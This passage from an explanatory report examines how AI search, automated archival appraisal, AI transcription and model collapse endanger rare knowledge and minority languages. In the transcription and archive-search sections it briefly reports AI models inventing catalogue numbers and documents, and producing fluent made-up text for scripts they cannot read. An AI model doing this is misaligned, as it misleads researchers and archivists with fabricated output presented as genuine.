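A system can also cite many pages and still depend on a few sites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.895 for the Chinese search engine Baidu and 0.500 for Google's results in Chinese. One site received 27 per cent of Baidu's citations.

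Before AI search, ordinary search engines already drew most of their news from a small number of popular outlets, according to earlier audits cited in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025). *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports an audit of four AI systems on 712 real queries, which found that the systems cited some sites repeatedly and a long tail of others hardly ever.

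*Navigating the Shift* (2026) examined less popular subjects directly, using 216 queries that compared consumer products or brands, half of them popular and half niche. For the niche ones, the AI systems relied on a concentrated set of shared sources. Someone who checks one system's answer against another's may therefore be getting both from the same few pages. However, even a niche kitchen appliance is far better documented than a village building technique.

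All these audits measure how popular the cited sites are, which is a poor guide to how rare their contents are. The Internet Archive is one of the best-connected sites on the web, and it might hold the only scan of the notebook. A little-known site may repeat what many others say about cement.

AI citations also change quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18 per cent of the pages cited in AI Overviews appeared both times, compared with 45 per cent of ordinary search results. This turnover might cause an obscure page to appear occasionally, and it makes a single audit weak evidence of a trend.

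### Visits to the sources

A citation helps a source only if people follow it. Aral and colleagues quote a Pew analysis from July 2025 in which Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits with an AI summary and 15 per cent of those without one. The two groups were different searches, and Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, where people would rarely have clicked a result anyway. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a survey, with no comparison group, in which large publishers' visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10 per cent from the year before.

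*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German. The German articles served as a comparison group because Google introduced AI Overviews for all US users in May 2024 but did not make them standard in Germany or France that year. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition are in Germany.

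Average visits to the English articles fell to 84.3 per cent of their earlier level. But visits to the German ones also fell, to 89.2 per cent, without AI Overviews. The effect is the difference between the two:

0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

This is a fall of about 5.5 per cent. A similar comparison with French gave 4.8 per cent. The English figures alone fell by 16 per cent, so attributing the whole fall to AI Overviews would give about three times the estimated effect. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits from search would have fallen by about 14 per cent.

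An earlier version of the estimate was higher, at about 15 per cent, as cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The current estimate covers only 2024, and the effect may have grown since then because Google now shows the summaries more often. Aral and colleagues found that Google answered 42 per cent of their US queries with AI in 2024 and 67 per cent in 2025.

Other sites have fared differently. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews appeared, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. They also cite a study in which people who started using chatbots then searched less and visited smaller websites less. Smaller websites are a closer proxy for rare knowledge than Wikipedia is, but a small site may still cover a common subject.

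None of these studies follows individual rare facts over time. Researchers could do this by choosing a few thousand facts, each recorded on a single known page, and checking every year whether the page still exists, whether search engines find it, whether AI systems cite it and whether anyone visits it. They would need site owners' records to count visits, because public statistics leave out the least-read pages. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, does not publish monthly counts of search visits below ten, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had to exclude articles that fell below that number before the change. If an article about the limestone brick went from nine search visits a month to none, the published data would not show it.

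## How archives use AI to select, describe and search records

An archive can keep a record that nobody reads, so archives are the main protection for knowledge that no longer appears in search results or AI answers. Someone must first decide that the record is worth keeping, a step called appraisal. Staff then describe it in a catalogue, store copies in more than one place and help readers find it.

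Archives lost rare material at each of these steps long before AI. An appraiser with limited shelf space is more likely to keep a complete series of ministry files than one engineer's notebook. A cataloguer with a backlog may describe a whole box in a single line. A leaking roof can ruin both copies of a record if they are stored together. Readers mostly request what the catalogue lists, so people who might notice the value of an unlisted record rarely see it.

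### How fast web pages disappear

The best measurements of how records disappear when nobody sets out to preserve them come from the web. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) checked in October 2023 whether about a million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023 still existed. A quarter had gone, including 38 per cent of the pages from 2013 and 8 per cent of those from 2023. In nearly two thirds of these cases the rest of the site still worked, so most losses came from routine maintenance of live websites.

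The count leaves out pages that still load but have changed. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes a Pakistani school in Tehran whose website changed enough in about two years to alter the visible record of what the school had been.

Losses also differ by language. Chapekis and colleagues followed Twitter posts for up to three months. By the end, 49 per cent of the Turkish posts and 42 per cent of the Arabic posts had disappeared, compared with 20 per cent of the English and 7 per cent of the Thai. Most of these posts disappeared because the whole account had closed, gone private or been suspended, so politics and platform rules probably matter more here than the size of a language.

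A web page that has gone offline can still be read if someone saved a copy. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked for 5.4 million web addresses in the Wayback Machine, the archive's public collection of saved pages. The sample includes news sites, government sites and pages that Wikipedia cites.

| State of the page on the live web | Saved in the Wayback Machine | Not saved there |
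|---|---|---|
| Still works | 56% | 18% |
| Dead | 16% | 10% |

The Wayback Machine had saved about three fifths of the dead pages, which is the 16 per cent of all pages shown in the table. The Internet Archive's summary understates this by giving it as about 15 per cent of dead pages. Older pages did worse. Of the general web pages from 2013, about 15 per cent were dead but saved in the Wayback Machine, and another 23 per cent were missing from both the live web and the Wayback Machine. Recent years look better partly because the Internet Archive has imported Common Crawl's collection, from which the sample came.

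### Programs that recommend what to delete

In July 2022, the UK's Cabinet Office permanently destroyed 1,663,180 files based on a program's recommendations. Its *Automated Digital Document Review* explains that the program doesn't use machine learning because staff lacked enough labelled examples to train it. Instead, they listed words and phrases typical of important records, and others typical of redundant or trivial ones, and gave each a weight. A term counts for more if it appears often in a file, if few other files contain it and if the file is short.

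For file types that are often worth keeping, the program recommends deleting a readable file only if it contains a trivial term and no valued term. For types that seldom hold anything important, such as saved web pages, it recommends deletion if the file simply contains no valued term. This rule puts rare material at risk, because a file about a subject that the list's compilers never thought of may contain none of their terms.

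The Cabinet Office estimated that the program's error rate was probably below 0.6 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for human reviewers. The Cabinet Office's limit for wrongful deletion is 1 per cent. If 0.6 per cent of the destroyed files had historical value, that was about 10,000 files.

A limit of this kind can hide a much larger loss. In the file types that the program deletes most readily, the Cabinet Office estimates that at most 1 per cent of files are valuable. A program that deleted every one of them would therefore make very few errors. Archivists also need to know

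share of valuable files lost = valuable files deleted / all valuable files

Suppose 500 files in a collection of 100,000 are valuable and the program deletes 400 of them. Its error rate would be 0.4 per cent, well within the limit, but 80 per cent of the valuable material would be lost.

Testing on a sample has limits too, because it can miss rare records. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in November 2025, suggests checking 1,000 randomly chosen items in very large collections. If six were errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true overall error rate would be about 0.2 to 1.3 per cent. But a kind of record that makes up one file in 10,000 has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

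The case for such programs is that there are too many records for people to read. The Cabinet Office estimates that one person can review at most 200,000 documents a year, so the 5.1 million files that the program has reviewed would have taken one person more than 25 years. *AI for accountability*, published by the UK's public research funder, UKRI, puts the department's full digital backlog at 59 years of manual work. Australian government agencies' digital holdings grew from 424,902 terabytes in 2024 to 1,028,246 in 2025, according to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*. Files that nobody reviews may be lost when somebody switches off the old server.

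Language models can work from meaning instead of a fixed list, but they have other problems. *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (Watkins and Twist, 2026) describes how New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, tried one on records of its own work since 1865. The museum had to match 32,000 records to legal classes that determine whether it keeps, transfers or destroys them. Matching words failed because the catalogue and the legal schedules used different vocabularies. For example, "donation" could mean money in one and a new museum object in the other.

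At first the model produced classes that didn't exist. Simplifying the layout of the schedules and adding keyword hints and automatic checks raised its success rate to about 75 per cent, where success meant choosing a class that a human appraiser could reasonably have chosen. The cost was NZ$12 per thousand records. At that success rate, the museum would still have had about 8,000 records to correct, without knowing which ones.

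Many of the failures were defensible given the short catalogue entries. A record classed as research would stay at Te Papa, while a similar one classed as agency history would go to the national archives, and the entry often fitted both. The model lacked the staff's knowledge of which records might help the museum trace how it had acquired objects in colonial times. Checking its choices took a long time, and Watkins and Twist decided not to proceed. They now think it may be better to improve the descriptions first.

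*AI Insights* also raises the more radical possibility of keeping a daily AI summary of each person's office chats and routinely deleting the messages. The guidance describes the idea as experimental and meant for low-value material. But a summary keeps what seemed important that day, and historians often want other details, such as an objection that one official raised and then dropped. Once the messages are deleted, nobody can check the summary against them.

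### A correct description that hides the notebook

*Vidya* (2026), which presents a system for writing catalogue entries with language models, notes that digitised records often lack the descriptions needed to find them in a search, because writing descriptions by hand is slow and expensive. NARA, the US National Archives and Records Administration, has used AI to tag about two million digital records for visitors to its museum, and is piloting automatic catalogue entries. Its inventory of AI projects gives no error rates for either.

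Suppose the engineer's notebook with the limestone brick recipe is one of two million scanned records. The recipe takes up two of its 90 pages and gives the brick's local name. The rest is about site visits, wages and the price of cement. A model asked for a short description writes "Engineer's notebook with notes on construction costs and building materials" and adds the tags "construction" and "India". The description and tags are accurate, but they leave out the recipe and the brick's local name.

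A builder who searches the catalogue for the brick's local name gets no results. A search for "building materials" finds the notebook along with, say, 20,000 other records. Checking each one for a minute would take more than eight 40-hour weeks.

A hurried cataloguer might have written the same description, and a box marked "miscellaneous" was even less helpful. But the automatic entry looks finished, so the notebook leaves the backlog and no archivist has a reason to open it again. If the archive makes the full transcript searchable as well as the description, a single mention of the brick's name is enough for a researcher to find the notebook, provided the software read the name correctly.

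### Reading scripts that few people can read

Machine reading can open collections that only a few specialists could use before. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports on handwritten rolls from courts such as the King's Bench. No existing model produced a useful transcription, but one the researchers trained got 79 per cent of the words right. Simple statistics on which words follow each other raised this to 82 per cent, and correction by Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 88 per cent. The specialists who read the transcriptions found that using them saved a great deal of time.

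In one case, however, Gemini's correction increased the number of errors. A program that replaces unlikely words with likely ones poses the same risk to rare names as the likelihood filters in recursive training.

Errors affect searches for rare things more than searches for common ones. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites character error rates of 5 to 7 per cent on English manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If 6 per cent of letters are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a ten-letter word comes out intact is

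0.94¹⁰ = 0.54

A search will usually find a document that contains the word three times, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the word was transcribed correctly at least once. If the word appears only once, the search misses it nearly half the time. Archives can raise the chance of finding a single occurrence to 88 per cent by letting the search accept one wrong letter.

This matters for collections such as the 36 million index cards on Second World War prisoners of war and civilian internees that the International Committee of the Red Cross is digitising. Relatives will be able to search for what happened to one person, whose name may be on only one card. If software read the cards with the error rate above, an exact search for a ten-letter name would fail nearly half the time, and a more tolerant search about an eighth of the time.

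AI transcription is much less accurate for less common scripts. *CHURRO* (2025) scored programs' transcriptions of historical handwriting from 0 to 100, with 100 being perfect. A commercial program from Mistral scored 58.6 on English, 35.6 on Latin, 3.6 on Khmer and 1.7 on Sanskrit. Specialised training improves accuracy. *Quid est VERITAS?* notes that the CHURRO model, a small open model trained on 155 historical collections, was more accurate than commercial alternatives and much cheaper.

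When AI models can't read a document, they often produce text anyway instead of leaving a blank page that would warn the archivist. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) found that models faced with an unfamiliar script tend to produce fluent text in a script they know. In a test for CHURRO, another model recognised an eighteenth-century Dutch document as a letter, couldn't read it, and produced the Dutch for "This is a letter." A catalogue of such transcripts would appear complete, but searches for what the documents actually say would fail.

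Software can misread uncommon letters even in a familiar script. *MUDIDI* (2026), a study of 30 multilingual dictionaries, found that software read the English, French and Russian parts almost perfectly but tended to replace special letters in other languages with similar, more common ones. These errors can turn a rare word that the dictionary was meant to record into a different word.

Results on clean modern pages are better. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) tested three programs on computer-generated pages in more than 200 languages and 31 scripts. The best averaged a character error rate of 7.88 per cent, which fell to 5.66 per cent when the researchers made it retry whenever it got stuck repeating itself. Old paper with stains and handwriting would be harder. Many small languages have few pages online and much more in print, and *GlotOCR Bench* describes scanned books as a largely untapped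 source of training data for them. If the community that speaks a language agrees, an archive could supply later models with material that web crawling would miss.

### Search by meaning and invented references

Search by meaning is designed to find relevant records even if they don't contain the searcher's exact words. A builder could find the notebook without knowing the brick's local name. NARA is piloting this kind of search for its public catalogue and also plans a chat service. The European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg already offer chat assistants that retrieve digitised documents and use them to answer questions, with references.

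These tools can help a first-time visitor find a document that a keyword search would miss. They can also make the digitised part of an archive seem like the whole, because an assistant can't retrieve records that nobody has scanned. Neural rankers may also favour overviews over practical notes, so an archive has good reason to keep its keyword search too.

The ICRC's *Important notice* warns that general chatbots invent catalogue numbers, documents and even whole platforms. Some current models decline most questions they can't answer, but others still guess on more than half. The notice therefore overstates the problem when it says that chatbots always produce an answer, even when the sources don't contain one.

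The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email, Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Some of these questions cite unique documents that don't exist. Staff can quickly check whether a journal is real, but proving that a unique record doesn't exist is much harder, and the library expects to limit the time it spends trying.

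That limit could hurt people who are looking for records that exist. A builder who writes, "I believe you hold an engineer's notebook with a recipe for limestone bricks," but can't give a catalogue number sounds much like someone with a reference from a chatbot. An archivist who has spent the morning searching for records that don't exist may reasonably give up after ten minutes.

### News sites that block web archives

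Fear of AI training is also reducing the number of pages that web archives save. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that The New York Times began blocking the Wayback Machine completely in late 2025. By April 2026, 241 sites were refusing the Internet Archive's crawler, the program that collects pages (Fortune, 2026). A month later, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cited a count of more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited the Archive's access. Comparing the two counts doesn't show growth, because the second covers only local sites.

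Publishers have some grounds for concern. A 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets, and several publishers are suing AI companies over the use of their articles. They have less evidence that companies take articles through the Wayback Machine. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the Guardian had documented no such case when it limited the Archive's access. The Internet Archive, which has an interest in the dispute, quotes a journalist who found that no publisher could point to one. The Archive also limits how fast anyone can download pages, though a company willing to download slowly might still collect them.

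When a publisher blocks the Wayback Machine, pages that nobody else has saved can be lost if it later redesigns its site or closes. Suppose a thousand local stories go offline as quickly as the pages from 2013 did. After ten years, 380 would be gone from their sites. If the Wayback Machine saved the same share as before, about 150 of those would survive there and 230 would be lost. If the sites blocked it and nobody else kept copies, all 380 would be lost.

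Publishers may keep their own copies, but these aren't always complete. The director of the Wayback Machine recalls a New York Times researcher saying the paper used the service to find material missing from its own archives. Losing material from small papers is a greater worry for rare knowledge, because a report on a village meeting or the death of the last brickmaker may appear only in one local paper.

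### Who keeps the originals

The mathematical models in which accumulation prevents collapse don't include storage costs, refusals of permission to copy, or officials who have to clear servers by a deadline. Accumulation protects rare knowledge only if somebody keeps the originals, and for most rare records that means an archive.

The original of a handwritten record matters because today's transcript will be out of date within a few years. If each new model corrects the previous transcript and garbles 5 per cent of the rare words that are still correct, 77 per cent of them will be correct after five rounds. At the same error rate, starting again from a scan of the page gets 95 per cent right each time, and that share rises as models improve.

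A scan may not preserve everything in a record. A 2014 US law required NARA to set standards for digitising records "with a view to the disposal of the original records", and NARA's 2023 rule extends those standards to permanent paper records and photographic prints. With good standards, disposing of the originals is reasonable for typed forms, but a scan of an annotated notebook might lose faint pencil marks that a later method could have recovered from the paper.

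Marking descriptions as AI-made takes comparatively little work. If each entry records which model wrote it and when, an archive that discovers a fault in one model can find all the affected entries and redo them. But the label has to stay attached to the record when it is shared, because a developer who receives only the text won't see a note in the archive's catalogue. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 AI training datasets in which over 70 per cent lacked essential information about who had created the material.

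Collections completed before AI-generated text became common are valuable for a similar reason. The Internet Archive has saved pages since 1996, and almost everything it saved before late 2022 was made by people. Researchers can use such a collection to check whether a claim existed before a chatbot could have invented it. But a fixed collection can't contain anything people have learned or written down since.

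Copies protect a record best when they are unlikely to be lost for the same reason. If each of three copies has a 10 per cent chance of being lost over a century, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. Web archives and programs such as LOCKSS, which DSHR's Blog (2024) describes as the first specialised archive for academic literature, add copies under separate management. But the losses are not independent if all three archives use the same appraisal program, because a notebook that scores badly in one will score badly in the others.

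People still approve deletions at the Cabinet Office. The National Archives' *Using AI for digital selection in government* concluded from tests of commercial tools that AI can't replace records managers. *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study of government archives, describes a series of sieves in which simple programs remove the obvious rubbish and experts judge what remains. This makes good use of the experts, but they never see any valuable records that the early sieves remove. Checking all 1,663,180 deletions would have taken one reviewer about eight years.

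Reviewers could learn more from a few days' work by reading the files that least resemble anything on the program's lists, as well as a random sample. An archive could also keep a random 1 per cent of the files it is about to destroy, which would have been about 16,600 files in this case. Any single irreplaceable file would have only a 1 in 100 chance of surviving, but historians could later use the kept files to estimate what the destroyed ones had contained.

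## Indigenous and minority-language knowledge

An archive can keep only what somebody has written down or recorded, but many Indigenous communities pass on much of their knowledge by word of mouth. Ole-Henrik Bjørkmo Lifjell, a member of the Sámi Parliament's governing council, mentioned these oral traditions when he opened the Internet Governance Forum session *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025). He also said that large technology companies "may not see indigenous languages as profitable markets".

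The written record in these languages is usually small. Of the 341 languages with an active Wikipedia, 53 are African, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that these 53 together have less than 5 per cent of the articles. Grammar can further limit how much a model learns from a small collection of text. Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026) reports a lecture in which the Mexican academic Manuel Mager Hois explained that models designed for languages with far more text are poorly suited to the complex word structure of many Indigenous American languages. If one verb can express what takes a whole sentence in English, most verb forms will appear once or never, even in a fairly large collection.

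A recording can leave out much of a story's meaning. Suppose a community tells a story about a river only in winter, and only two families may tell it. The teller can point to the places where the ice is thin and correct a child who has misunderstood. A transcript keeps the words, but a model trained on it won't learn who may tell the story, or when, unless somebody wrote that down too.

### Losses that began before AI

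Almost half of the world's 7,168 living languages are endangered, according to Ethnologue database figures cited in Islands Business' *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* (2026). More than 88 million people speak a language that may not survive this century. Most of the causes the article lists long predate chatbots. Governments suppressed languages or taught only in the national one, families moved to cities, and young people needed a dominant language to find work. The article attributes Indonesia's 425 endangered languages to a policy that made Indonesian the only language of education and government.

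A language survives if children learn it, and none of these causes involves training data. AI also played no part in the loss of the limestone brick.

AI could still speed up the decline. The Italian novelist and interpreter Diego Marani, whom the article quotes, expects AI translation to "render the study and learning of languages superfluous". A grandchild who can follow her grandmother's stories through a translation app has less reason to learn the language. But translation could also remove a reason to give up a language, because its speakers could use it at the hospital or in court. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by comparing communities that get good translation tools at different times.

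### Wikipedias written by people who don't speak the language

In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee decided to close the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* explains that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the only active administrator had to keep finding and deleting it. The committee also mentioned a "seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland". It moved what was left to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

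Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't know the language. Machine translation made the damage easy, but the edition was vulnerable because hardly any speakers were there to correct it.

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran standard cleaning programs on every Wikipedia edition except the English one. The programs removed 29 per cent of all articles, mostly because they were nearly identical to others. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 per cent of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80 per cent of its 6.1 million articles as near-duplicates. Bots had generated much of this material from templates, without any language model.

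These figures don't show how much of Wikipedia is machine translation, because a program that looks for duplicates won't flag a fluent translation. Programs that look for machine translation are also unreliable. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on particular subjects or translation systems often fail on others, especially in languages with little text.

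Bad Wikipedia pages can reach AI models in several ways. Developers train on Wikipedia directly, and quality filters often treat it as an example of good writing. Tatariya and colleagues point out that it also supplied the training text for a program that sorts Common Crawl's pages by language. If much of a language's Wikipedia edition is garbled, such a program may accept garbled pages from the rest of the web and reject good ones. A model trained on the sorted pages then translates badly, and people post its translations. Eurac Research calls this a "doom loop".

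In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the roughly 144,000 pages tagged as Yiddish in mC4, a large multilingual training collection that predates ChatGPT. Only 42 per cent came from known Yiddish sources. At least 30 per cent were machine-translated, typically from websites that had generated copies of themselves in many languages. Another 22 per cent were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Machine translations made up at least 38 per cent of the non-Hebrew pages. The audit establishes that machine-translated and mislabelled text gets into training data, but not that each new model makes the problem worse.

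### The argument that small languages collapse first

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that model collapse will reach low-resource communities earlier and harm them more. It counts communities that lack money and computing power as low-resource, as well as those with little text. The position paper lists eight mechanisms. For most of them, researchers have measured the general effect, usually in English, and Jarvis and colleagues infer how it would affect a small community.

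| Mechanism | What researchers have measured or proved | What the position paper infers |
|---|---|---|
| AI text feeds back into training | Narrowing in small models, mostly in English | Small languages have too little human text to dilute it |
| Rare items disappear first | Loss of rare words and sentence structures | Whole languages and minority views will behave like rare items |
| Extra data help less | A proof for regression with some synthetic data | Small communities can't collect enough text to compensate |
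| Human text is expensive | Cost estimates based on assumed wages | Communities will turn to synthetic text |
| Filters remove unusual text | Removal of dialect text by word lists | Efforts to remove AI text will remove rare human usage |
| Old views persist | A political shift in GPT-2 retrained on US news | New terms and movements won't enter the models |
| Further training erodes skills | Drift in models trained on a narrow task | Small languages will deteriorate fastest |
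| Languages build words differently | Effects of how software splits words in southern African languages | Collapse will differ between languages |

The third mechanism would especially harm small languages. Using a regression model from Dohmatob and colleagues, Jarvis and colleagues calculate that cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic. A company might find a hundred times as much text in English, but nobody could in Greenlandic.

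The only new measurement in the paper by Jarvis and colleagues is weak evidence. They used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several languages, before and after adding sentences that the model had generated. Perplexity started higher for languages such as Albanian and Indonesian than for English, and it fell in every language after the addition. But the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of text. The test also measured how well the original GPT-2 predicted the mixture, so it doesn't show what a retrained model would lose. The paper's text and the caption of its graph give different sample sizes. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary.

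In a simple resampling model, where each generation of text is drawn at random from the last, rare words are easier to lose from languages with less text. A word that makes up one in a million words appears about 10,000 times in ten billion words of text, but only ten times in ten million. Ten copies could well disappear within ten generations, while 10,000 are practically safe. A word can therefore be as common among Greenlandic speakers as its equivalent is among English speakers and still be much easier to lose, because there is less Greenlandic text.

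Jarvis and colleagues also suspect that the synthetic share will grow faster in small languages. They reason that the amount of AI text will follow the number of speakers, whereas the amount of human text depends on wealth and access. If two languages have a million speakers each and AI adds 100,000 pages to both, the synthetic share will be 10 per cent in a language with 900,000 human-written pages and 50 per cent in one with 100,000.

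Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33 per cent of English-only web pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 17 per cent of pages with no English. The gap was less than one percentage point in early 2023. The higher English share is so far the opposite of the pattern conjectured for small languages, but the conjecture remains open because the non-English group combines all other languages. A different pattern in Greenlandic could easily be lost among German and Japanese pages. The multilingual test used to correct for detector errors also covered only nine languages.

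Jarvis and colleagues themselves raise a further objection, that people tell a model which language to use. A whole language therefore won't disappear from a model's output by chance, as a rare word can, while people keep asking for it. The greater risk is to what the language contains. For example, a model could keep producing correct, simple Greenlandic long after it stopped using the words for particular kinds of ice.

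According to Jarvis and colleagues, small communities that publish AI text in their language may contaminate their own data, but if they don't, their share of the world's text may shrink as more is published in other languages. The researchers recommend that governments and universities build collections of text known to be written by people.

### What speakers and libraries have achieved

Greenlandic Wikipedia's failure isn't typical of small languages. Tatariya and colleagues sorted Wikipedia editions into four tiers by how much of each their cleaning programs removed. Of the languages with the least data, 113 had editions in the best tier. The researchers take this as a sign of dedicated moderators, which seems plausible, although an edition without duplicates can still contain mistakes. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia, finds that editors in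 such languages also lack sources and would benefit from tools that help them write articles.

Katz and colleagues assembled 915 million words of Yiddish, about three times as many as the Yiddish part of mC4 contains. Almost four fifths came from more than 12,000 scanned books in the Yiddish Book Center's digital library. They then trained an existing model with eight billion weights on this text for about 207 hours on a single processor. The resulting model did better than open models of similar size across their Yiddish tests, and its Yiddish sounded less like German. Careful scanning can make up for poor web text with modest computing if a language has a rich printed record, but an oral language lacks the books this requires.

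University researchers built the Yiddish model. They used the books under an agreement with the library, but collected posts from two discussion forums because the pages were public. They removed usernames and other identifying details from the posts. Many researchers would consider that careful, but advocates of Indigenous control over data would still ask whether the people who wrote the posts had any say in their use.

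In other projects, speakers take part without being fully in charge. IMUNA's *UNPFII 2026 Update Brief* (2026) describes Adi Vaani, an AI translator for Indian tribal languages including Santali and Gondi. Community experts helped collect and check the data, but the government's Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched the tool. In Mexico, the network Rising Voices involved speakers at an earlier stage. In May 2026, it brought together fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal or Ch'ol to discuss whether they wanted to use AI at all, and if so how.

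### Whether to put knowledge into AI systems

Many people want AI to support far more languages. In September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation (ABC News, *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI*, 2026). *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents machine translation for 1,600 languages, between a fifth and a quarter of those listed in Ethnologue.

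Speakers of minority languages have practical reasons to want AI that understands them. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) describes how Kiado Cruz, a Zapotec communicator from Mexico, spoke to an AI assistant in his language and it replied with an apology for not understanding him. If speakers can use Zapotec only at home and need Spanish everywhere else, AI becomes one more place where they have to switch languages.

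Marco Martínez, an activist who speaks Ayuujk, a Mexican language, thinks people wrongly assume that a language revives once an AI system has learned it. He cares most about planning and passing the language on to children. He sees "no point in the language being there" when "the code does not belong to us".

The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil objects on different grounds. She holds that all languages have an equal right to be used in every sphere, and she criticises states for encouraging storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care or the courts. She writes that nobody would dispute that these languages belong in AI if people owned digital technology in common. She asks whether, as things are, "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". She also worries that opponents of AI could become so purist that they are unable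 to act.

Cruz's experience and Aguilar Gil's criticism are compatible, since both concern languages that people can't use where they need them. People disagree more sharply over whether a community should accept tools it doesn't own while it waits for better ones. A community whose language has only a few elderly speakers may not have time to wait, but an AI tool won't necessarily produce new speakers.

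UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, acknowledges that AI can fix a living practice in one form. If a model always gives the version of a song recorded in 1974, learners may treat later versions as mistakes. A United Nations article (2026) says that AI may help safeguard endangered cultures, but warns of "reducing Indigenous knowledge into information to be processed and monetized".

Communities may also have good reasons to keep knowledge from outsiders. If the two families with the right to tell the winter story die out, the community may prefer to lose the story rather than publish it. An outsider counting missing stories would then record a loss that the people entitled to decide had chosen. The engineer's notebook raises a similar problem, because the brickmakers may have shown a visitor their method without agreeing that anyone could publish it.

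### Rules for who decides

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Under these principles, a community should benefit from its data and have the authority to govern it. People who work with the data should be able to show how their work supports the community, and should put its rights and wellbeing first at every stage. The principles complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A researcher could follow all the FAIR principles and still publish a story that a community tells only in winter for anyone to download at any time of year.

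The organisation Local Contexts provides Traditional Knowledge labels, which a community can adapt and attach to individual records in a museum, library or archive. One label marks material that people should use only at certain times of year. Others mark material as restricted to women or men, as sacred, or as not for commercial use. The labels explain a community's rules but aren't legal licences, so they depend on people respecting them.

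In 2026, UNESCO promoted *data commons*, in which a community sets the terms on which others may use its language and cultural data. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes a September meeting in New York that UNESCO convened with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre. Participants called for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the first stages of design. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announced a programme from the same three organisations that offers six months of online training and mentoring to five or six Indigenous-led projects.

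The Living Library reports on a webinar that explored data commons as "a middle path toward true data self-determination", with Maui Hudson of Local Contexts among the speakers. AIthropology Lab notes, however, that the programme creates no binding rules, that communities have less money and technical capacity than companies, and that a technology company helped to convene the discussion.

A community's rules about who may hear a story, and when, are easier to enforce if an AI system retrieves the story from the community's own archive than if it has been trained on it. For a story that may be told only in winter, the archive can check the season and whether the person asking has permission before releasing it, and can withdraw it later. Once a developer has trained a model on the transcript, the archive can't make those checks, and removing the story from the model's weights would be very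 difficult.

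## Whether thinner knowledge could lock in values and beliefs

*Lock-in* occurs when a set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change. The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a wide audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he describes value lock-in as an event that makes a single value system last for an extremely long time. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* gives a stricter definition, in which nobody can still change the values that determine the long-term future. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls several claims behind this picture contentious, including the claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity".

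*AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether an institution could hold to one set of values for millions of years with the help of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any mental work people can do.

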